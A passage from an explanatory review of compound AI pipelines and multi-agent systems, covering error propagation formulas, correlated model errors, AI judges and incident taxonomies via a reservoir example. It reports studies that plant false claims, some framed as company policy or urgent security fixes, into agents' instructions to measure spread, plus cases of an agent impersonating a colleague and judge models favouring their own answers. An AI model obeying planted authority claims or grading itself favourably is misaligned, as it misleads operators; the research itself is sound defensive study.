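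These generators received only text, so part of the gap may come from the missing pictures rather than the use of separate models. A pipeline that passed pictures along, as Genflow does with the last frame of each scene, might do better. Among the other single models, SenseNova-U1.5 (3.49) and Emu3.5 (3.24) also beat the best pipeline, but BAGEL scored only 1.70. Keeping every earlier picture in a model's context can worsen results, because irrelevant or faulty pictures interfere with new ones. The Tencent model therefore creates reference pictures of the main characters at the start and later retrieves only the earlier pictures that belong to the current scene. It has no interface between a planner and a generator, but its designers still had to decide what information each step should receive.

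*GEMS* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that repeatedly revises an image from a generator with 6 billion parameters. The pipeline beat a leading commercial model, Google's Nano Banana 2, on the image generation test GenEval2. The result covers only images, and repeated revision takes extra computing.

None of these studies compares a frontier model that produces text, images and speech with a pipeline of equally strong parts. Google's Gemini Omni may eventually allow such a comparison, but Lanquist's *Omni experts share what excites them most about the model* (August 2026) still presented its first release as a tool for making and editing video. Google also held back speech editing at launch, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026).

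### What each design offers

Orchestration is attractive in practice mainly because it can add abilities to a strong model without retraining it. In *Omni-IO Skills*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 outside tools and written procedures, then tested them on 90 tasks with text, images, audio, video, documents, code and 3D models. The additions raised the share of tasks for which GPT-5.6 Sol could accept all the inputs from 40% to 100%. Its quality score, which counts unsupported tasks as zero, rose from 27 to 75. Most of that gain came from wider coverage, since the model had already scored 67 on the tasks it could accept. Li and colleagues did not test an any-to-any model, so their results do not show which design is better.

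The system does show how to make parts replaceable and hand-offs visible. Its procedures refer to an ability, such as speech synthesis, and a separate settings layer determines which supplier provides it. An engineer can therefore change the supplier without rewriting the procedure. The whole system still needs testing again afterwards, as the biased forecaster in the previous section shows. The software also records every intermediate result, with its settings and any earlier version it came from. If a step fails, the software cancels only the steps that depend on it. At the reservoir, a failed image generator would stop the map but not the spoken warning, and an engineer could check the list of flooded roads before the map or the warning went out.

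An any-to-any model has fewer interfaces to specify and test, and it can use details from a picture or a voice that nobody thought to put in a field. If it produces the map and the warning in one pass, both can draw on the same internal context, which makes agreement easier but does not ensure it. *Unison* (2026), a 2,169-task test that covers consistency between what a model understands and what it generates, found serious limitations in current text-and-image models. When an any-to-any model makes a mistake, there may be no intermediate message for an engineer to read. A designer can have the model write out its plan first, but then has to check that the map and the recording follow it.

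A single model could also respond faster because it avoids separate calls. *AR-Omni* (2026) describes one that produces speech in real time, though its images are worse than those of specialised systems. Hyeon and colleagues did not measure delay or cost, so their test cannot show whether the any-to-any models were faster or cheaper. Combining everything in one model may also weaken safety. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which tested 16 models, reports weaker safety in current models that combine understanding and generation.

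The water authority could also mix the two designs. One any-to-any model could produce both the map and the recording, because the two have to agree. The river forecaster could remain separate, so that engineers can test it against past floods and replace it when a better one is available.

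## How do errors grow as they pass from model to model?

Whichever design the water authority chooses, the output of one step becomes the input of another, so a mistake in the first can cause a mistake in the second. The experiments that measure this use language-model agents and document search, and none took place in a utility or a hospital.

### When every step must succeed

Suppose a system has n steps and the result is right only if all of them succeed. Let p_1 be the probability that the first step succeeds, p_2 the probability that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on. The reliability of the whole chain is

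R = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

If each step has the same reliability p whatever happened before it, the chance that all n steps succeed is R = p^n. The reservoir system has six steps. At 98% each, all six succeed in 0.98^6 = 88.6% of runs. At 95% each, the figure is 73.5%. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. In a longer job of 69 steps, an agent with 99% reliability at each step has slightly less than an even chance of finishing without an error.

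The formula applies even when steps run at the same time. The vision model, the speech recogniser and the river forecaster work in parallel, but the recommendation still needs all three to be right.

Checks help a great deal. If a check catches and repairs a share d of a step's errors, the step's reliability becomes

p' = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

With p at 95% and d at 70%, the error rate at each step falls from 5% to 1.5%, which makes the chain 91.3% reliable. Although the checks miss 30% of errors, they cut the share of runs that fail from 26.5% to 8.7%. These figures assume that the checks never spoil correct outputs. If each check also spoiled 2% of them, the chain would be only 81.3% reliable.

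Using one fixed p for every step also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. In a storm, rain can blur the camera picture while wind drowns out a crew's voices. The chain would be 95% reliable if all six steps always failed together, and 70% reliable if no two ever did. Shared causes tend to raise average reliability, but they concentrate the failures on the nights when the authority most needs the system.

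### What happens after an error enters

The chain formula assumes that every error makes the final result wrong, but many errors are harmless. For example, the speech recogniser can misspell a crew member's name without changing how much water to release. A harmless error has the same effect on the calculation as one that a check repairs. If 40% of errors at each step are harmless, a chain of six steps that are each 95% accurate gives a correct result 83.3% of the time instead of 73.5%.

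The damage an error does depends on what the next component needs. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a chain in which a text recogniser reads documents, a search tool retrieves passages from the recognised text, and a language model answers questions from those passages. It compared the results with those from a correct transcript. For very long or very wide documents, recognition errors lowered both the retrieval score and the share of correct answers by 20 to 22 percentage points, which suggests that most of the damage happened in the search. For documents whose visual style carries meaning, the retrieval score fell by only about 11 points, but the share of correct answers fell by 41. The search tool still found most of the passages, but the language model could no longer answer from them.

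Giving the language model the page images instead of the text raised accuracy on the visually styled documents from 40% to 52%. The images can restore what the text left out, but using them lowered average accuracy across all documents from 74% to 53%.

Later steps can also correct an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of their 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. On desktop tasks, three models resolved between 46% and 66% of their errors, while GPT-5 resolved 33% on web tasks. In one run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed the mistake and reopened the site. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised its mistake, and the problem disappeared as it carried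 on with the task.

A small extension of the chain formula allows for recovery. Let q(t) be the probability that the work contains no uncorrected error after step t. Let e be the chance that a step introduces an error into correct work, and r the chance that a step corrects an error already there. Then

q(t+1) = (1 − e) × q(t) + r × (1 − q(t)).

If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error (e) and a 50% chance of correcting an existing one (r), a six-step task ends correctly 91.0% of the time. That figure falls to 79.2% when r is 10%, and to 73.5% with no recovery. Over a long task, the probability that the work is correct (q) settles at r / (r + e) instead of falling towards zero, so even a modest chance of recovery makes long tasks more likely to end correctly.

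The reservoir system would probably recover from errors less often than the agents that Duan and colleagues studied, because those agents could see on the screen what their last action had done. The image generator draws its map once and gets no feedback if a road on it is wrong.

An error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the record of the task, and that larger models did not avoid this. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception, with accuracy at the hundredth turn that stayed stable regardless of earlier errors. The effect matters where recovery is possible, because a model that keeps adding errors is less likely to end up with correct work. It does not change p^n, which already counts a chain as failed after its first error.

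Agents often fail to recover from errors even when they have the evidence they need. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the first fault in each of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong information.

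In one example from their paper, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

These findings are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which leaves out tasks where the system recovered from an error. Wang and colleagues also relied on a language model to classify the faults, but one of their results came from a plain text search of the logs instead. In 26 of 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the ordinary software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

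### One agent or several

Adding agents creates more places for errors to enter, but also more chances to catch them. To measure the net effect, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with teams using the four communication patterns (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). They tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Each team shared the computing budget of a single agent.

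The best result came in financial analysis, where centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The worst came in Minecraft, where independent agents lowered the rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and patterns, the average change was −0.3%.

The results depended heavily on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could follow regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and then crafting. Centralised teams split the work into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the last was necessary, and used their budget on messages.

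Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination takes as much effort as before. On software repair and command-line work, this rule matched the results in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. Other results did not fit the rule. On office tasks, a single agent averaged 63%, yet decentralised teams reached 66%. In command-line work, a single agent averaged only 34%, which should have left room for a team to improve, but centralised teams fell to 28%.

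The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts success from a model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. The term for diminishing returns has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, but this rises to 0.105, which is not significant, when the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

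The equation as a whole has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. It is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. Its top-ranked design was the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models in web research, it ranked the hybrid pattern first each time, while a centralised or decentralised team did best. An engineer could use such an equation to decide which designs to test first, but would still need to test them.

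The teams in these comparisons used copies of one model. In a smaller trial on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 configurations. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points less on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points more, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger members.

The weaker model did less harm as the orchestrator than as the workers. A team with GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 scored 21%, compared with 19% when GPT-5 directed GPT-5 nano, and the Claude and Gemini teams showed the same pattern. Strong models from different companies did not necessarily work well together. Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 scored 17%, less than half the 37% of an all-Gemini team. The evidence is thin, and the paper gives two different scores for the all-strong centralised Claude team, 32%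 and 43%, so it is unclear whether the best mixed Claude team, at 42%, did much better or slightly worse. The trial also covered only general language models, not a team like the reservoir's, whose forecaster and speech recogniser do jobs that the language model does not.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. It would be easy to take this to mean 17 times as many wrong answers, but the paper defines two kinds of amplification. The task-level kind is a ratio of error rates,

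A_task = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that fail. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks on average, independent teams in 37.0% and centralised teams in 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here, because even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

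The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which is the extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. This definition is hard to apply to independent agents, which send one another no messages and have no coordination failures in the paper's own breakdown of errors. Trace-level amplification also had no significant effect on success once the equation included the other measures of coordination.

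The paper also reports a third measure, the change in the rate of factual errors compared with a single agent, which was +4.6% for independent agents.

| Measure | What it counts | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level amplification | Failed tasks | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
| Change in factual errors | Factual errors found by checkers for each benchmark | +4.6% | −22.7% (average of all patterns in which agents check one another) |
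| Trace-level amplification | Extra work from coordination failures | 17.2 times | 4.4 times |

Independent agents do somewhat worse than one agent on both of the first two measures. Centralised teams make fewer factual errors but do not complete more tasks. A team can get its facts right and still fail because it used up its budget on messages or lost information between agents.

Adding links between agents can increase some errors. The rate of numerical drift, which covers accumulated rounding and unit-conversion mistakes, was 21% to 24% with a single agent and 18.3% in centralised teams. It rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, where rounding errors passed along the extra links. These errors would matter more than most in a system that calculates water releases.

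A simple model shows how much amplification to expect. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n agents that work on separate parts of a job, each with an independent error rate e. The job fails if any error reaches the final result. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − e)^n, the chain formula turned round, and it can never exceed n × e. The amplification compared with one agent doing one part is therefore

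A = [1 − (1 − e)^n] / e ≤ n.

If a reviewer sees all the outputs and catches a share d of the errors, e(1 − d) replaces e inside the inner bracket, and the limit falls to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three coding agents each make an error 10% of the time. Without a reviewer, the job fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, an amplification of 1.43. For the six reservoir steps, each correct 95% of the time, the amplification is 5.3 without checks and 1.7 with checks that repair 70% of errors.

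Kim and colleagues' independent teams usually had three agents, so this model would cap their amplification at 3. Banu, who worked from an earlier version of their results, describes the 17.2 figure as a ratio of error rates but warns against putting it into the formula. The model also makes teams look worse than they are, because its baseline is one agent doing only one part. A single agent doing all three parts would also have three chances to make an error.

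### How one false statement spreads

When agents read one another's messages, a single error can reach all of them, a possibility that Banu's model leaves out. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested this in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents per team. They placed one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted another agent as affected if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if the agent rejected it.

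The statement reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the statement from spreading.

In the two frameworks with a central manager, CrewAI and LangGraph, a false statement that began with the manager reached all the agents. One that began with a worker reached only 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A centralised design therefore contains a faulty worker much better than a faulty manager. At the reservoir, the language model that writes the recommendation also supplies the map and the spoken warning, so its errors are the hardest to contain.

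Xie and colleagues model the spread like an epidemic. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an affected message passes the error on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The formula resembles the one for recovery, except that the chance of picking up an error now grows with the number of affected neighbours.

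The researchers derive from this that an error should grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its links feed back on one another. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another's messages, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four others. It is zero for a one-way chain, so this test gives no warning there, although an error can still pass from each step to the next. In the researchers' one-way chain of five agents, a planted codeword reached about 92% of them. The reservoir's task list also runs one way, so its engineers could not rely on this test.

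The near-total spread probably overstates what an ordinary mistake would do, because the false notice sat in an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to follow. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages. A plain claim rarely reached the final result, though it did so in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. When the researchers gave the claim apparent authority by presenting it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. A forecast that arrives in its proper field may have the same kind of authority, even if it is wrong.

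Their defence tracks where each claim came from. Software between the agents splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns it to the sender with the evidence, for rewriting. The lightest mode forwards the remaining claims with a warning label, and the strictest checks every one against outside evidence.

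The researchers compared this with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it. Self-review kept the false claim out of the final result in 32% of runs, compared with 89% for the lightest tracking mode and 94% for the strictest. Although self-review averaged 32%, it stopped at least 73% of plain claims in each framework tested, but at most 19% of those presented as policy or a security fix. In a related test without any defence, about 2% of runs stayed free of the claim.

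Tracking takes time and computation. Each safely completed task took 92 seconds with self-review, 150 seconds with the lightest tracking mode and 218 seconds with the strictest, which also used about four and a half times as many tokens as self-review. An engineer planning releases over several hours could accept that delay, but it would be too long for an operator responding to a grid fault.

Detecting false claims achieved very little unless the system also blocked them. When Xie and colleagues switched off the blocking but kept the detection, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the false claim. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in failed runs, where warnings did not lead to repairs. In the chain formula, d should therefore count only the errors that a check removes.

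Blocking can also stop useful work. Two rival defences kept the false claim out in 79% and 76% of runs, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without it. If a system withholds its recommendation during a storm, the engineer has to decide without its help.

The tracking system can confirm or reject a claim only if it has something reliable to compare it with. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for this purpose. The location of a data source is easy to look up, but a forecast of the next six hours of inflow can't be checked this way because the inflow hasn't happened yet. The record could still show which gauges and model version produced the forecast, so that an engineer who doubts it knows what to check.

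## Can the models check one another?

An engineer who doubts a forecast might ask other models for a second opinion. That opinion is less useful if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three reviewers and a vote

Suppose three reviewers check each recommendation. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

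3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

With nine such reviewers, the majority would be wrong in only 0.09% of cases.

This reasoning comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. As Eckhardt and colleagues point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, it does not automatically carry over to mistakes in design. Suppose 60% of each reviewer's errors have a common cause, such as a misleading figure that all three receive. The cause is present in 6% of cases, and then all three are wrong. In the other 94%, each is wrong 4% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is now wrong in

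0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³) = 6.4%

of cases. (This puts each reviewer's total error rate slightly below 10%. Holding it at exactly 10% gives 6.5%.) Extra reviewers barely help, because no number of them can bring the figure below 6%.

The common cause also makes agreement weaker evidence. If each question has only two possible answers, a unanimous verdict from three reviewers is wrong about once in 730 times when they are independent, and about once in 15 times when the common cause is present.

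### The same program, written 27 times

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions together, and taking the majority output. The promised reliability of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently. John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson tested that assumption.

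*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

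The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given the individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures were independent. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs.

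Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the problem was too small, that the experiment's student programmers had worked without proper development rules, and that their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study with stricter development methods, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

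The reply reports that single versions failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 0.004%, a roughly 17-fold reduction. At the failure rates in the original paper, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not calculate the method's reliability as if failures were independent, not that the method was useless.

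*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs, though written with different tools and in different languages, made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

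Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. The other 47 averaged 173. The worst group of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together in each of the three languages. Voting protects well against one bad program, but not against a mistake that most voters share.

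### How often language models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether different models make the same errors, using data on more than 350 models. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions.

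Two models that both answer a multiple-choice question correctly always agree, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time, but the models' mistakes matched 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

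Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. On the larger one, models with the same architecture or of similar size also shared more errors. More accurate models shared more errors too, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. Accurate models may share errors partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models are especially likely to choose them. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

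More recent tests have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

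n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The test may exaggerate the problem because it deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes.

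Average correlation can also hide the worst failures, in which every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Correlations between pairs do not determine β. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions and no pair's failures are correlated. All three might never fail on the same question, or they might all fail on a quarter of the questions.

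Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the questions. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is uncertain because it rests on only 17 questions, but one would expect such an excess from a common cause like the one in the voting example. An authority that wants to know how far it can trust a panel should therefore count the cases on which every member fails.

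Accuracy often matters more than variety when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of their tests, which read the models' internal states, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both checkers accept 10% of false claims, that difference lowers F from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving one checker's error rate lowers F to 2.9%. In the actual tests, mixing families made little difference, lowering F from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the internal states and raising it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

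Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer can give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "the inflow will exceed 200 cubic metres per second" and "the inflow will not exceed 200". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses the more dangerous case, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

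### AI judges and their own answers

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will also grade that model too highly, because it marks the shared wrong answers as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the other models, and found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Some judges also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. In simulated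 consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

This can happen even if a model doesn't recognise its own writing. A model that tends to leave out a certain warning when it answers may not notice that the warning is missing when it grades. No doctors ranked the answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

Other studies disagree about how general the bias is. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that the models it tested as judges of images and text tended to favour their own output, and that some favoured related models. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, while nine marked them down and three showed no clear bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for any of the three model families it examined.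 A hospital that wants an AI judge to approve another model's advice would therefore need to test that pair against answers that doctors have marked.

### When everyone uses the same model

The same problem can affect separate institutions when many of them rely on one algorithm, which is called an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can make everyone worse off, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

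In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. In an invented example, one candidate is excellent. The algorithm ranks this person first 70% of the time and second 8% of the time. A firm's own staff find this person 55% of the time if they are still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

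| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 39.0% | 50.8% |
| Firm uses its own staff | 35.8% | 39.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 39.0% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 39.9% if both had used their own staff. If the algorithm misjudges that candidate, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas separate staff would have assessed the candidate independently. The best combined result comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff, because one of them then hires the excellent candidate 86.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% when both use the algorithm.

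Monoculture can also cause the same people to be refused everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined records of about 4 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Pymetrics' algorithms scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

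Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics overstate the harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. The paper accepts that a variety of algorithms can bring in more information, although one algorithm that combined them all might do as well.

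The argument about fixed numbers fits intensive-care beds better than public benefits. If a hospital wrongly turns one patient away, another patient gets the bed. But if every benefits office uses a model that misreads the same kind of document, eligible people lose payments and nobody else receives them. An appeal to another office with the same model would probably fail too.

### A second model or a river gauge

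In the reservoir example, suppose a rainfall station stops reporting during the storm and the river forecaster treats the missing readings as zero rainfall. It predicts an inflow of 150 cubic metres per second when the true figure is 300. The language model applies the operating rules correctly to the wrong forecast, and the authority asks a second language model to check its recommendation.

If the second model receives the same forecast, it will probably agree with the first, even if the models come from different companies, because it has no new information about the river. It could still catch a misapplied rule or a contradiction between the map and the warning, because those errors arise after the forecast.

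A gauge upstream would show 300, and the engineer would know that something was wrong. The gauge must not be one that already feeds the forecaster, or both could repeat the same faulty reading. A physical calculation offers another check, because water that enters the reservoir must either leave it or raise its level:

inflow = release + (surface area × rise in level) / time.

If the authority is releasing 100 cubic metres per second and a reservoir of 2 square kilometres is rising by 36 centimetres an hour, the inflow is 300 cubic metres per second. This calculation depends on the camera that reads the water level and the gates, but not on the rainfall stations. A crew member who can see the river also has separate information, but a second engineer who reads the same recommendation on another screen does not.

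Gorbett and colleagues' formula can roughly estimate how much the gauge reduces undetected errors. Suppose the forecast is badly wrong in 5% of storms. If a second language model accepts nine out of ten of those forecasts, 4.5% of storms still have an undetected error. If the gauge is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's, both are wrong in only 0.1% of storms. But a storm can damage gauges or cut their power, so the errors may be related. A correlation of 0.2 between them would raise the figure to 0.7%, still far below the 4.5% with the second language model.

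When the gauge and the forecast disagree, the engineer can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A dam has no such safe default, because opening the gates or keeping them closed can cause a flood. The authority therefore has to decide before the storm what the engineer should do if the gauge and the forecast disagree.

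## Where do such systems break in use, and which safeguards help?

A water authority needs to know which faults are likely so that it can prepare for them before a storm. The closest evidence comes from business software and open-source tools. In a workshop paper, *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in compound AI systems. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and failure reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised reports that companies supplied.

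The collection included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the cause, and either users noticed the effect or an alarm summoned an engineer. It therefore shows which failures people find and explain, but not how often such systems fail.

Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories, by where the fault began. The table's last column adds an invented equivalent at the reservoir.

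| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Search index out of date or out of step with the rest (16) | A search returns the drought rules during a flood |
| Generation | 31 | Invented statements based on irrelevant material (12) | The recommendation cites a rule that does not exist |
| Tool | 29 | One slow tool holds up the others (10) | A slow weather service delays the forecast and everything after it |
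| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries (9) | The orchestrator keeps requesting a forecast that keeps failing |
| Integration | 24 | A value changes type between components (8) | A missing rainfall reading arrives as zero |

Some of these faults are expensive or disruptive but easy to notice. In eight of the ten incidents with a slow tool, the whole system's throughput fell by 60% to 80% within minutes, because the orchestrator kept every waiting request open and ran short of memory. In another case, a tool returned a malformed reply, and the orchestrator retried all weekend, which cost $2,400.

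### The search index that changed

In 51% of the incidents, the quality of results fell while every technical health check still passed. People took 4.2 days on average to detect this silent degradation, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy's main example is a system that searched a collection of documents and had a language model answer questions from what it found. Such a system uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores the vectors of all the documents. When a question q arrives, the software compares its vector with that of each document d, usually by their cosine similarity,

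cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

which is 1 when the two point the same way. The closest few documents go to the language model.

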